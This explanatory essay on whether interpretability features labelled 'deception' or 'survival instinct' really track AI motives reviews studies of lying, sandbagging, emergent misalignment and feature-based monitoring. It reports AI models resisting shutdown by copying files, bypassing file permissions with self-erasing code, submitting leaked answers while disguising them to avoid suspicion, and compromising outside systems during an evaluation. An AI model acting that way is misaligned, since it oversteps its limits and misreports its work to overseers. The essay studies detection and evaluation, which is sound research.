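If F represents the topic, it should fire on both the objection and the agreement, whether the text is about the scheduling agent or the model. If it represents a character's resistance, it should fire only on the objection. If it represents the model's own situation, it should fire on "You will be retired" but not on the text about the scheduling agent. The stated and implied versions test whether F depends on particular words. A feature for the phrase "switched off" would not fire on the sentence about the successor, although a reader would understand both to mean the same thing.

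One pair is weak evidence, because swapping "objected" for "agreed" also changes a word, and F might be responding to that word or to objections of any kind. The experimenter needs many pairs with different wording, and some control pairs in which the assistant objects or agrees to something harmless, such as a new logo. If F fires more strongly on the same side in at least 15 of 20 pairs about shutdown, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a feature that was equally likely to fire more strongly on either side would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

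Pairs of this kind can distinguish between F's motive label and the topic label "text about AI systems being switched off", which both scored 0.95 on detection. If the experimenter writes 20 passages in which an AI calmly accepts shutdown and F fires on 18, the motive label is right on only 2, because it predicts that F won't fire on any of them. The topic label predicts that F will fire on all 20, so it's right on 18. Adding these passages to the original test lowers the motive label's balanced accuracy to 0.83 and the topic label's to 0.94. Twenty passages are a small sample, and F's true rate of firing on such text could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, but even 68% is far above the 0% that the motive label predicts.

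The 18 passages don't rule out the motive reading. The model itself may dislike shutdown, and F may register that dislike whenever the subject comes up, however calm the character is. But then the best evidence for the label, that F fires on text about AIs that want to stay on, would no longer support it, because F would fire on the same passages whether it represented the topic of shutdown or a dislike of it. Only the model's behaviour could distinguish the two.

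### Trying to break a label

Contrast pairs test only the differences an experimenter has thought of. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, went further and searched for text on which a label fails. They studied "reasoning features", which earlier researchers had identified by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. Step-by-step solutions also use words such as "wait" and "let" more often, so a feature for those words would look like a feature for reasoning.

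Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. They write the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that recurs in most reasoning, such as "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and is spread over k − 1 other directions. A sparse code with penalty λ keeps the cue at strength a − λ/2. The average squared length that it keeps from the varying part is at most

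b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length. If the varying part covers 25 directions, the code keeps at most 48% of it. With 100 directions, it keeps at most 5%, because the typical strength in each direction is 0.1 and the penalty removes anything below 0.2.

The same problem may affect motives. An AI that wants to avoid shutdown might plead, stall, copy its files or flatter the operator, while words such as "shut down" appear in most of these scenes. An SAE could capture those words but miss most of the other signs of the motive. The mathematics assumes fixed directions at right angles and leaves out how an SAE learns them, so it shows how this could happen but not that it does.

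Ma and colleagues required a genuine reasoning feature to fire much more on reasoning than on other text, not to fire on other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and to keep firing when the reasoning is reworded. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text.

They then inserted the tokens that most activate each feature into ordinary web text. In one version they put three single tokens at the start, throughout the text, or in place of random words. In others they inserted two two-token phrases, one three-token phrase, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They measured the rise in activation in standard deviations (Cohen's d) and classified each feature by the version with the largest effect.

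Between 45% and 90% of the features responded. This counts rises as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and taking the largest of several effects makes a response more likely to be found. Under the stricter threshold of 0.8, a few words still activated between 23% and 66% of the features in the three main models.

The features that survived this test went to Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to break them:

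1. It read a feature's top tokens and strongest passages, and proposed what the feature detects.
2. It wrote text with that pattern but no reasoning. A text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
3. It reworded passages of real reasoning while keeping their content. A rewording counted as a false negative if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.
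4. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

Gemini examined 248 features and classified none as genuine. For 236 of them, it reported high confidence that the feature responded to something else, often an opening such as "Let's break down" or the formal style of "We are given".

This is strong evidence against the labels, but the test is very strict. Few features match any label perfectly, and a capable model with ten attempts might find three failures even for a good label. Running the same search on uncontroversial features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would show how often it rejects labels that most people would accept. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could still be spread over many features, or that some features could mix reasoning with the phrases that usually accompany it.

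They also steered one model with each of its top three features separately, at twice the feature's maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. None of the features improved the model's reasoning, but steering at that strength could easily have lowered accuracy by damaging the model in general.

The insertion test for F would put "deactivate" and "please don't" into a recipe. The search for false negatives would reword the scene with the ship's computer to keep the plea without its usual vocabulary: *By Friday there would be nothing left of it, and it asked them, once more, to wait.* If F fires on the recipe but not on the reworded plea, it is responding to certain words, and its label describes the context in which those words usually appear.

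### Labels that hide a feature's direction

A label can name the right subject but mislead about which side of it the feature represents. In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B towards five behaviours, including "survival instinct". To choose features, they gave GPT-4o-mini each feature's label and top tokens and asked whether the feature was related to the behaviour. Their prompt defines survival instinct as "comfort or willingness to be turned off or modified by humans", which is the opposite of what most people would take the term to mean.

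The reversal looks consistent and inherited from an earlier project, with "Survival Instinct" naming a scale on which higher scores mean more acceptance of deactivation. The dataset description uses the same definition, and the scoring prompt gives a 1 to answers that accept deactivation and a 0 to answers that resist it. The features that GPT-4o-mini selected also fit this definition, with labels about willingness, readiness and the acknowledgement of closure. Wang and colleagues took their data from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), in which the "positive" side of Survival Instinct is already an AI that is "happy to be turned off or destroyed" and the "negative" side is an AI with a strong survival instinct.

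Steering reduced the share of answers that failed to accept shutdown from 28% to 12%. The results table lists this as a rise in the success rate for survival instinct from 72% to 88%, which anyone reading only the table would misread as the model becoming more self-protective.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same family of data in *Less is Enough*, and two of them had also worked on the 2025 paper. Their instructions to the model that judges features define survival instinct in the ordinary way, as wanting to stay on. The term "survival instinct" could therefore refer to opposite features in the two projects.

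One feature that passed as relevant in the later project fires on insults. Six of its ten strongest passages are "How incompetent are you?", and another is "Now you're just talking nonsense." The judging model's written explanation was that such remarks test a chatbot's survival instinct by challenging its usefulness. None of the ten passages mentions shutdown. If the feature were later listed under "survival instinct", a reader could not tell that it fires on insults.

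The training example that Li and colleagues generated from this feature again makes the direction unclear. In it, an insulted chatbot can either apologise and offer to help, or complain that the user is trying to shut it down. The apology counts as matching survival instinct, on the grounds that it keeps the conversation going.

SAE features can't have negative activations, so a single feature doesn't represent wanting to stay on with positive values and accepting shutdown with negative ones. It fires either for one of these attitudes or for the topic as a whole. Labels such as "survival instinct", "honesty" or "attitudes to oversight" don't make clear which of these a feature represents. A feature labelled "deception" might fire most strongly when a model promises not to deceive anyone. Testing features on pairs of examples that contrast resistance with acceptance would expose such mistakes,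 and writing each label as a full sentence, with a subject and an attitude, would make them harder to make.

### Why ground truth for intent is scarce

Contrast pairs work well for the topic and character readings because the experimenter writes the passages and knows what is in them. Testing the motive reading requires cases where a model really did act to avoid shutdown, and others where it did the same thing for a different reason. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't have such cases for deception. The argument applies to other motives with little change.

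If we know two of the three things a person believes, wants and does, we can often work out the third. With animals, we can usually take the wants for granted, because most animals want food, safety and mates. With a language model, we see only the behaviour. Its beliefs change with the prompt, and researchers disagree about whether it has any drives at all, so a given action fits many combinations of beliefs and wants.

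Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe three ways an apparent case of strategic deception can turn out to be something else.

An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to affect what Alice believes. To distinguish a reflex from a strategy, the experimenter has to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play may be trying to make its owner think it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner clearly doesn't believe it, the simpler, second explanation looks more likely.

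One widely used test casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents and has the President ask it about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own upright posture and steady voice, as if it were role-playing a character in a thriller. When asked directly, newer Google models mostly said such prompts were implausible as real instructions, and Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.

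When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. Smith and colleagues think the prompt really changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claims were false but honest.

An agent that copies its files before a replacement arrives might be repeating a backup routine that training rewarded, playing the rogue AI in what it takes for a story, or acting on a belief that the operator wants the copies. All three possibilities complicate the tests on F. The contrast between fiction and the present task is especially vulnerable, since a model that detects the test may treat both passages as fiction.

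Scores such as recall are misleading when the ground truth is wrong. Suppose an auditor collects 100 transcripts of agents copying their files and marks all of them as shutdown avoidance, but 40 are routine backups. A feature that perfectly tracked shutdown avoidance would fire only on the other 60, for a recall of 0.60, while a feature that tracked file copying would fire on all 100, for a recall of 1.00.

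One answer starts from Smith and colleagues' own view that a system has a belief or goal to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behaviour. On that view, motives aren't the hidden facts that this argument seems to need. Enough varied experiments can establish a motive, and the shortage of examples is a practical problem. But a short chat transcript contains few actions that could contradict what the model says. Agents take more actions, so they offer better evidence, although their behaviour also has more possible explanations.

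### Whose goal it is

Suppose that someone overcomes these problems and shows that a model misled a person because misleading them was useful. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that the goal behind it might still not be the model's own. The paper describes four mistakes, and each can remain after an experimenter has ruled out the ones before it:

- treating a model's later report of a choice as proof that it had made the choice earlier
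- treating an answer as the one the model preferred, when random sampling picked a less likely one
- treating a preference for a false answer as a preference for misleading someone
- treating a deceptive strategy as the model's invention, when the prompt or the training data supplied it.

Shkolnikov tested for each of these in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one experiment, a model was told to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". When it was later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had assigned it a secret option, it gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. The models could keep a secret option they were given, but they didn't settle on one when told to choose.

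This matters when an auditor tries to check F by asking the model for its reasons. If an agent has copied its files and the auditor asks why, the model reads both the question and the record of the copying before it answers, so it can construct a reason that fits. If F fires during that answer, the firing is evidence about the explanation but only weak evidence about what the agent represented when it acted.

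The most relevant experiment puts the model in the role of Alpha, a trading system that has traded on a secret tip about a merger. A manager, Amy, asks whether it had received non-public information. Shkolnikov changed one condition at a time and measured how much probability the model gave to the answer that concealed the tip.

The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy didn't already know about the tip than when she did. So whether the answer could mislead her had a causal effect on this preference. The effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It averaged 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones.

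Some prompts included an instruction for Alpha to maximise quarterly returns. If the model had adopted that goal, the instruction should have increased concealment when concealment protected the profits and reduced it when concealment forfeited them. Instead, it increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points respectively in Gemma and by 9 and 4 in Qwen. The role seems to have made concealment more likely partly because the models associated profit-driven traders with hiding things. This part of the evidence is weaker because the models often failed Shkolnikov's checks on whether they had understood which answer would cost Alpha money.

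Finally, Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave Alpha a goal and a reason to hide the tip with prompts that also explained how to hide it. Although the models could perhaps have worked out the tactic themselves, explaining it raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

A feature could help cause goal-directed behavior without representing a goal of the model's own. For example, if a prompt casts an agent as a ship's computer determined to survive, and ablating feature F stops the agent from resisting shutdown, F would be helping the model play that role. The experimenter needs to remove the role and the goal from the prompt and run the test again. Software around the model can also supply a goal. Shkolnikov makes this argument about the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when models in a cybersecurity evaluation compromised outside systems. The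 task prompt set the objective, and the surrounding program kept calling the models until a stopping condition was met.

Shkolnikov's standard for a model's own goal is probably too strict for an audit. It counts training data as an outside source, and everything a language model does comes from its training and its input, so it's hard to see what could ever qualify. A weaker test is more useful to an auditor. If a model tends to prevent shutdown across unrelated tasks, without any instruction in the prompt to do so, then the tendency is the model's own in the sense that matters for predicting what it will do next. Where the tendency came from matters mainly to whoever has to train it out.

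### Models trained to have a hidden goal

Ground truth is scarce, so researchers usually create it by training a model to have a particular hidden property and then testing whether a method finds it. These models are called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Researchers know at least part of the right answer because they chose the property, and audits of hidden objectives rely on this.

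It is hard to check whether the training instilled what it was meant to. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of existing model organisms for the UK AI Security Institute and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say the sky is green might believe it, or might have learned the response without any belief behind it. It would not be lying in either case, so a lie detector would be right not to flag it, but the evaluation would count that as an error.

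They therefore trained 13 organisms, based on Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. Some secretly promote themselves over rival models, some deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English, and some hold a secret belief about the user's gender. One model in the last group was asked to translate a diary entry into French. It reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and then did so. A memorised denial wouldn't explain the translation, because there the model used the belief in a task that didn't ask about it.

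Methods that had worked on models instructed to lie did much worse here. The median balanced accuracy of detectors that use activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82. None of these detectors was an SAE feature, but the drop is a reason for caution about labels such as "deception", which an explainer usually writes from stories and web text about people who lie.

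The score of 0.82 overstates how well the method works, because Cooney and colleagues checked the organisms' beliefs by reading their reasoning and kept only secrets that a reader of the reasoning could find. They call this circular, since proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested a new detector on seven of these organisms and counted the lies that a monitor of the written reasoning had flagged, so it has the same limit. Neither test would cover a model that never writes down its motive, the case where an auditor would most want to rely on F.

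Smith and colleagues add that training on examples shapes what a model does, and that researchers have to check for an implanted belief in the same ways as for any other belief. An implanted goal may also differ from one that arises on its own. Researchers typically implant a goal by training the model on a few thousand similar examples, which could give the goal an unusually simple representation or produce only a set of habits that looks like a goal. An SAE trained on the original model may also have no feature for something the model learned afterwards.

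Model organisms would be most useful for testing what F represents if they came in matched pairs. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to believe that the user is female and others to believe that the user is male, so the secrets share a subject but differ in content. A shutdown version would train one copy of a model to avoid being replaced and another to welcome it, using the same scenarios and nearly the same words. If F represents the topic, it should fire about equally in both copies when they read that they will be replaced. If F fires mainly in the copy that avoids replacement, and ablating it there makes the avoidance rarer, the results would support the motive reading.

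## What happened when labelled motive features were used as evidence

Researchers have mostly used motive labels as evidence about models whose real motives nobody knew. They had a label, an episode of behaviour and sometimes a steering experiment. What each case established depends mainly on how the researchers chose the features and whether they tested the features' effects on the behaviour they wanted to explain.

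### Early features for deception and power-seeking

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for manipulation, secrecy, "treacherous turns", and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The passages that most activated the treacherous-turn feature included a complaint about websites that bring in adverts once they dominate a market, and a warning about prosecutors who break their word after a confession. None of the passages the paper printed for this feature involved an AI.

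Raising the secrecy feature to five times its maximum made the model write a plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to forget a word. The model claimed it had, though it can't do this. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Raising the feature to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. A search for labels about deception would have missed this feature.

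Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. They added that they hadn't shown any of their features to be useful for safety.

### Lies without active deception features

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features labelled as deception can be used to detect lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a few players secretly belong to a fascist party. A prewritten transcript puts the model in round six as the hidden fascist leader, and it wins if the other players elect it president. Two players ask it directly which party it belongs to. The rules forbid lying but state that nobody enforces this, and the prompt instructs the model to play ruthlessly to win.

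All 38 models lied about their party at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and the rate of lying varied. Grok 3, for example, lied in only 2 of 10 trials.

DeLeeuw and colleagues used a public SAE with about 16,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 and searched its machine-written labels for words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples of lying. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The paper describes this pattern without giving rates.

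The steering experiments used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a Goodfire SAE. The researchers replaced the parties with snails and slugs to avoid political associations. They picked more than 100 features by hand, many with labels about deception, and turned them down to −1 or up to +1, the ends of Goodfire's scale. The model kept claiming to be a snail. It lied with the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at either setting. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

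An appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie, but badly damaged the model's coherence.
- Raising a feature labelled as articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had otherwise been honest.

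The last exception is the only sign that one of these features could promote lying, and its label describes the victims.

At least three explanations could account for the silent features in Gemma, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are wrong | The features are also silent on ordinary stories about liars | Run them on new stories that fit the labels |
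| A narrower feature has absorbed part of their role | A feature for something like bluffing in games fires on the lie | Ablate the narrower feature and count the lies |
| The features represent deception as a topic | They fire on the rule against lying but not on "I am a Liberal" | Compare the rules with the model's speech |

The topic explanation seems the most likely, because a good liar in this game doesn't talk about deception. Gemma's speech, for example, was about open governance and transparency. The steering results in Llama also fit, because suppressing a topic can remove the word "banana" from a text, but "I am a Snail" contains no talk of deception to remove.

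But the evidence doesn't settle the question. The game's rules discuss deception at length, so a topic feature should fire when the model reads them. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report activations on the rules and on the speech separately. If the features were inactive on both, wrong labels or a narrow trigger would be more likely explanations. Absorption tends to be milder in small SAEs like this one, but that doesn't rule it out. The steering was done in another model, so nobody knows whether the Llama features were active during the lies that steering them failed to prevent.

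The game offers an unusually good control because a model playing a real Liberal could truthfully say the same words, "I am a Liberal", under the same pressure. A feature that fired only when the statement was false would be a serious candidate for representing the lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues leave further control conditions to future work.

Even so, the result is enough to show that inactive deception-labelled features aren't good evidence of honesty, although they are often treated as such. Showing this takes only a few clear cases of a model lying while the features stay inactive, which a small study can provide. The result doesn't show how often such features fail to activate on lies in other settings, especially as lying here was arguably a legitimate move in a game that the prompt told the model to win.

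The same paper reports more success with features chosen without using their labels. The researchers gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted the answers into those that made the trade, those that found the trade but did not make it, and refusals. Average activations differed clearly between trades and refusals. But the features that best separated these two groups had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", and an answer that places an order naturally differs from a refusal in these ways. Neither group was defined by lying, so the separation only weakly supports the paper's suggestion that the SAE captured ethical decision-making.

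### Deception features and reports of experience

A month later, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire features, including one with the same label about tactical deception, and got large effects. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, they investigated why models claim to have experiences. Their prompt tells the model to focus on its own focusing and keep feeding its output back into itself. They then ask whether it is subjectively conscious and request an honest answer.

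Berg and colleagues tested six representative features for deception and roleplay, with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". They varied each from −0.6 to +0.6. Suppression made "yes" nearly universal, and amplification made it much rarer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a "yes" were a performance.

They also steered with random groups of two to four deception-related features, running 50 trials with the features suppressed and 50 with them amplified. The model said it was conscious in 96% of the suppressed trials and 16% of the amplified ones. They write that, taken at face value, this implies the model may be roleplaying when it denies having experiences.

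That inference holds only if the labels describe what the features do to the model's answers. To check, the researchers applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. A language model judged 44% of the answers truthful under suppression and 20% under amplification. Suppression produced a higher share of truthful answers in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

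This second test shows that the features affect more than talk about consciousness. The direction of the effect also fits the labels, since increasing "deception" led to fewer true answers.

The comparison by Berg and colleagues doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than normal, because both scores come from steered models. Suppression improved truthfulness only if the ordinary model would have scored below 0.44, the score under suppression. If it would have scored 0.44, suppression had no effect and amplification caused the whole difference. If it would have scored 0.60, both interventions made the model less truthful. Berg and colleagues also don't report a control with random features.

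A model can also answer a TruthfulQA question falsely without lying, because the questions invite misconceptions and the model may be repeating what many people believe. The judge had to call each answer either truthful or deceptive, with no option for an honest mistake, so the test measures accuracy better than it measures honesty.

The steered answers suggest another explanation of the consciousness result. Under amplification, the model described its words as "a fabrication of awareness" and itself as a machine that keeps up an illusion. Steering may have pushed the topic of fakery into everything the model wrote, so that a question about consciousness produced an answer about fake consciousness. One of the six labels was "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". If that described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should have made the model hide that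 it was a machine, but the model became more likely to deny being conscious. The label may describe the prompts that activate the feature better than it describes the feature's effect on output.

Berg and colleagues tested whether suppressing the features merely loosened the training that makes models deny being conscious. They steered the model on prompts about other topics its training discourages, with 20 trials per topic, and had a classifier rate the answers from 1 to 5.

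With the features suppressed, average ratings stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. Amplification raised the average to 2.05 for toxic content and 1.90 for political content, and left the other three at 1.10 or below.

Suppression didn't release any of this content, which is evidence against a general loosening, but it could still have weakened the model's specific habit of denying consciousness. The rise in toxicity under amplification suggests that the features do more than control honesty.

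They repeated the steering with the self-referential prompt replaced by a history-writing task, a prompt to generate ideas about consciousness, or no opening prompt. The model never reported an experience, whichever way they steered. They take this as evidence that the effect is specific to the self-referential prompt. It also shows that suppressing "deception" isn't enough to produce a claim of experience, and that the prompt contributes too.

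The evidence supports the claim that, under this prompt, these features strongly affect whether Llama says it is conscious. It doesn't establish which answer is honest. Berg and colleagues say that their findings aren't direct evidence of consciousness.

The two steering studies are compatible. Berg's team steered between −0.6 and +0.6, the range they describe as most stable, and often changed several features together. DeLeeuw's team steered as far as −1 and +1, where some features produced incoherent text. The tasks differ even more than the steering. The game gives the model a role, a goal and a reason to lie, which may outweigh steering that is strong enough to change its answer to an open question.

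### An audit with a known answer

Neither team could check its interpretation against a known motive. Marks and colleagues (2025) could in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, because they had trained the objective into the model. They taught a model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws that the training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of specific behaviours.

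Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using SAE features, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke unusual behaviour. The fourth team, which could send the model prompts but had no access to its weights or training data, didn't find the objective.

This is good evidence that features can help auditors find a hidden objective. Auditors can follow an unexpected label to a training document or a behaviour and confirm their suspicion there, so the label doesn't have to be exactly right. For the same reason, the teams' success doesn't measure how often motive labels are correct. A feature for the topic of reward-model flaws could have pointed auditors towards the hidden objective even if it had no part in making the model exploit those flaws.

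### A persona feature chosen for its effects

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) started with an effect and then looked for a label, the reverse of the usual order. The effect was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, after the OpenAI team trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when someone asked it for quick ways to make money.

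To find out why, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and narrowed the features down in four steps:

1. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 prompts, and measured how much each feature's average activation rose.
2. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
3. They steered the original model with each of these, limited incoherent answers to 10%, and kept the ten features that most strongly produced misalignment.
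4. They interpreted those ten by reading top-activating passages, using labels from OpenAI's o3 and listing the tokens that each direction favours.

The feature with the most control over misalignment got the label "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the retrained versions. It was active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined. In some cases, its activation could be used to detect that a training procedure was producing misalignment before this was visible in the model's sampled answers.

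This feature had only the tenth-largest increase in activation, so the size of the increase didn't show which features mattered most, and the steering step was essential. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview similarly reports no clear correlation between features' causal effects and how much their activations changed in the later stages of training.

The causal result doesn't depend on the label. If someone renamed the feature "villains in fiction", steering with it would have the same effect. The word "persona" adds an explanation of why training on bad car advice leads to bad advice on other subjects: the training strengthens a type of character who would also give bad advice about money.

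Some support comes from a different model and doesn't depend on an SAE or its labels. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was adopting a "bad boy persona" or playing "AntiGPT".

Picking the best ten of 1,000 features by their steering effects makes large effects likely, even if some come from chance or from features that just promote offensive text. Steering the misaligned models away from the feature is therefore a more convincing test, because it shows that the feature matters to behaviour that training had already produced.

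The evidence supports a claim about the model's character more than one about its goals. The team counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, and explicitly excluded answers that only expressed a wish for more power. A model that answers 44 questions like a villain might also pursue a villain's aims as an agent, but these tests don't show that it would.

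*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeats the two-way steering test on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The test raises candidate features in aligned models and lowers them in misaligned ones, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. Because these models and their SAEs are public, other researchers can test a persona label without access to GPT-4o's activations.

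### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used features more widely in April 2026 to look for misbehaviour in transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview's training. It trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then listed concepts including deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), unsafe behaviour and distress.

An automated pipeline built contrast pairs for these concepts and used them to identify matching features. Staff added other features they had noticed in individual transcripts. Selecting features with contrast pairs is better than a keyword search, because a feature has to distinguish between examples, not just have a promising label. But the strength of this evidence depends on the pairs. If one passage describes deception and the other an ordinary conversation, a feature that tracks only the topic will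 easily distinguish them.

For each transcript, Anthropic recorded a feature's highest activation and flagged the transcript if this reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Any given feature would therefore flag about 1% of transcripts similar to the calibration set, even if none contained misconduct. With 50 independent features, about 40% would get at least one flag. Longer transcripts also have more chances to reach the threshold. A flag shows that a feature fired unusually strongly, which is only a reason to read the transcript.

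Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, filtered the rest for worrying behaviour, and had people review the most concerning. This removes the most obvious topic errors. But the later stages select for bad behaviour, so the published examples can't show how often a flag is right without a count of the flagged transcripts that turned out to be harmless.

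One example shows why the reviewers were needed. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while it considered doing so. Anthropic accepted the result as a valid solution, but worried that rewarding an act the model represented as wrong might encourage worse behaviour elsewhere. That concern depends on the label being correct, because a feature for apologies or for breaking an implied rule might also have fired.

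Anthropic came closer to claiming a motive when it analysed an episode in which the model searched for credentials it lacked. As the search went on, features fired for persisting after failure, trying a fallback and discovering a reward. Anthropic said these reflected the model's "drive to accomplish goals", and speculated that the model's desire to complete the task had outweighed its assessment of the risk.

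A simpler explanation is that the features were responding to the transcript's content. It contained repeated errors followed by new attempts, so a feature for persistence would fire on it whether or not the feature represented a drive. The reward-discovery feature also fires on phrases such as "jackpot", which suggests that it responds to any lucky find. For this episode, the company reports steering with the "unsafe and risky code" feature, which had the opposite effect from what the obvious reading implies. It does not report steering with the features that supposedly showed the drive.

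### The cover-up episodes

The most serious claims concern early versions of the model that broke a rule and then hid it. Anthropic saw this in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing and found no clear case in the final version. It examined two transcripts in detail.

In one case, the model lacked permission to edit certain files and found a way around the restriction. It designed the workaround to remove itself afterwards, and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions fired while the model wrote a key part of the workaround, and features for strategic manipulation fired during the clean-up.

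In the other case, the instructions barred the model from reading database records that contained the answer. While debugging something else, the model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked figure without disclosing the accident. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning that the result should look "tight but not implausibly tight". As it did so, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active.

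Anthropic concluded from such episodes that the early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where their outputs and written reasoning left this unclear. "Aware" could mean that the model represented the action as deceptive, or that it chose the action because it would deceive someone. The evidence mainly concerns the first, weaker meaning.

The strongest evidence in the database episode is the model's written reasoning, which includes the goal of avoiding an implausible result. A feature labelled as avoiding suspicion could have been responding to those words, so it adds little to the transcript.

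The timing of the activations is more informative. No concerning feature fired when the model wrote the broad search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information fired once the answer appeared. Anthropic took the earlier lack of activation as a sign that the search was an accident. The transcript makes an accident plausible, but the lack of activation adds little evidence, because deception features also stayed inactive during lies in the Secret Agenda game.

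The features matter more in the permissions episode, where the model had given an innocent reason for the clean-up. Several features with related labels pointed to concealment, as did the output of an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe a single activation vector in words. In a separate episode, though, the verbalizer's description was more innocent than the labels suggested.

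Another possible explanation for the feature evidence is that the concealment features respond to code that removes its own traces, regardless of who writes it or why. Such code resembles malware, and features for malware and backdoors had fired while the model planned the workaround.

A contrast pair could test this by having the model write the same self-removing change twice, once with permission and once without. If the features fired equally both times, they would represent the technique and not an attempt to deceive. If they fired only without permission, the case for awareness would be much stronger.

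Anthropic reports no steering or ablation for the two cover-ups, so it is unknown whether the features contributed to the concealment. It could have tested them with the method it used to study destructive actions, in which it cut transcripts just before the action, generated new continuations and steered the model with emotion, personality and SAE directions.

Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and steering towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer. The negative emotions seem to have made the model stop and deliberate more often. An auditor with only the labels would probably have guessed these effects wrongly, although the directions came from stories about characters with each emotion, not from an SAE.

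The two cover-ups therefore provide fairly good evidence that the model represented concealment while it concealed something, but much less evidence that it was acting on a standing goal of deceiving people. Anthropic doesn't claim that the model had such a goal. It was fairly confident that the model's severe misbehaviour came from trying to complete a user's task by unwanted means, rather than from an unrelated hidden aim.

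### Changes for Claude Mythos 5

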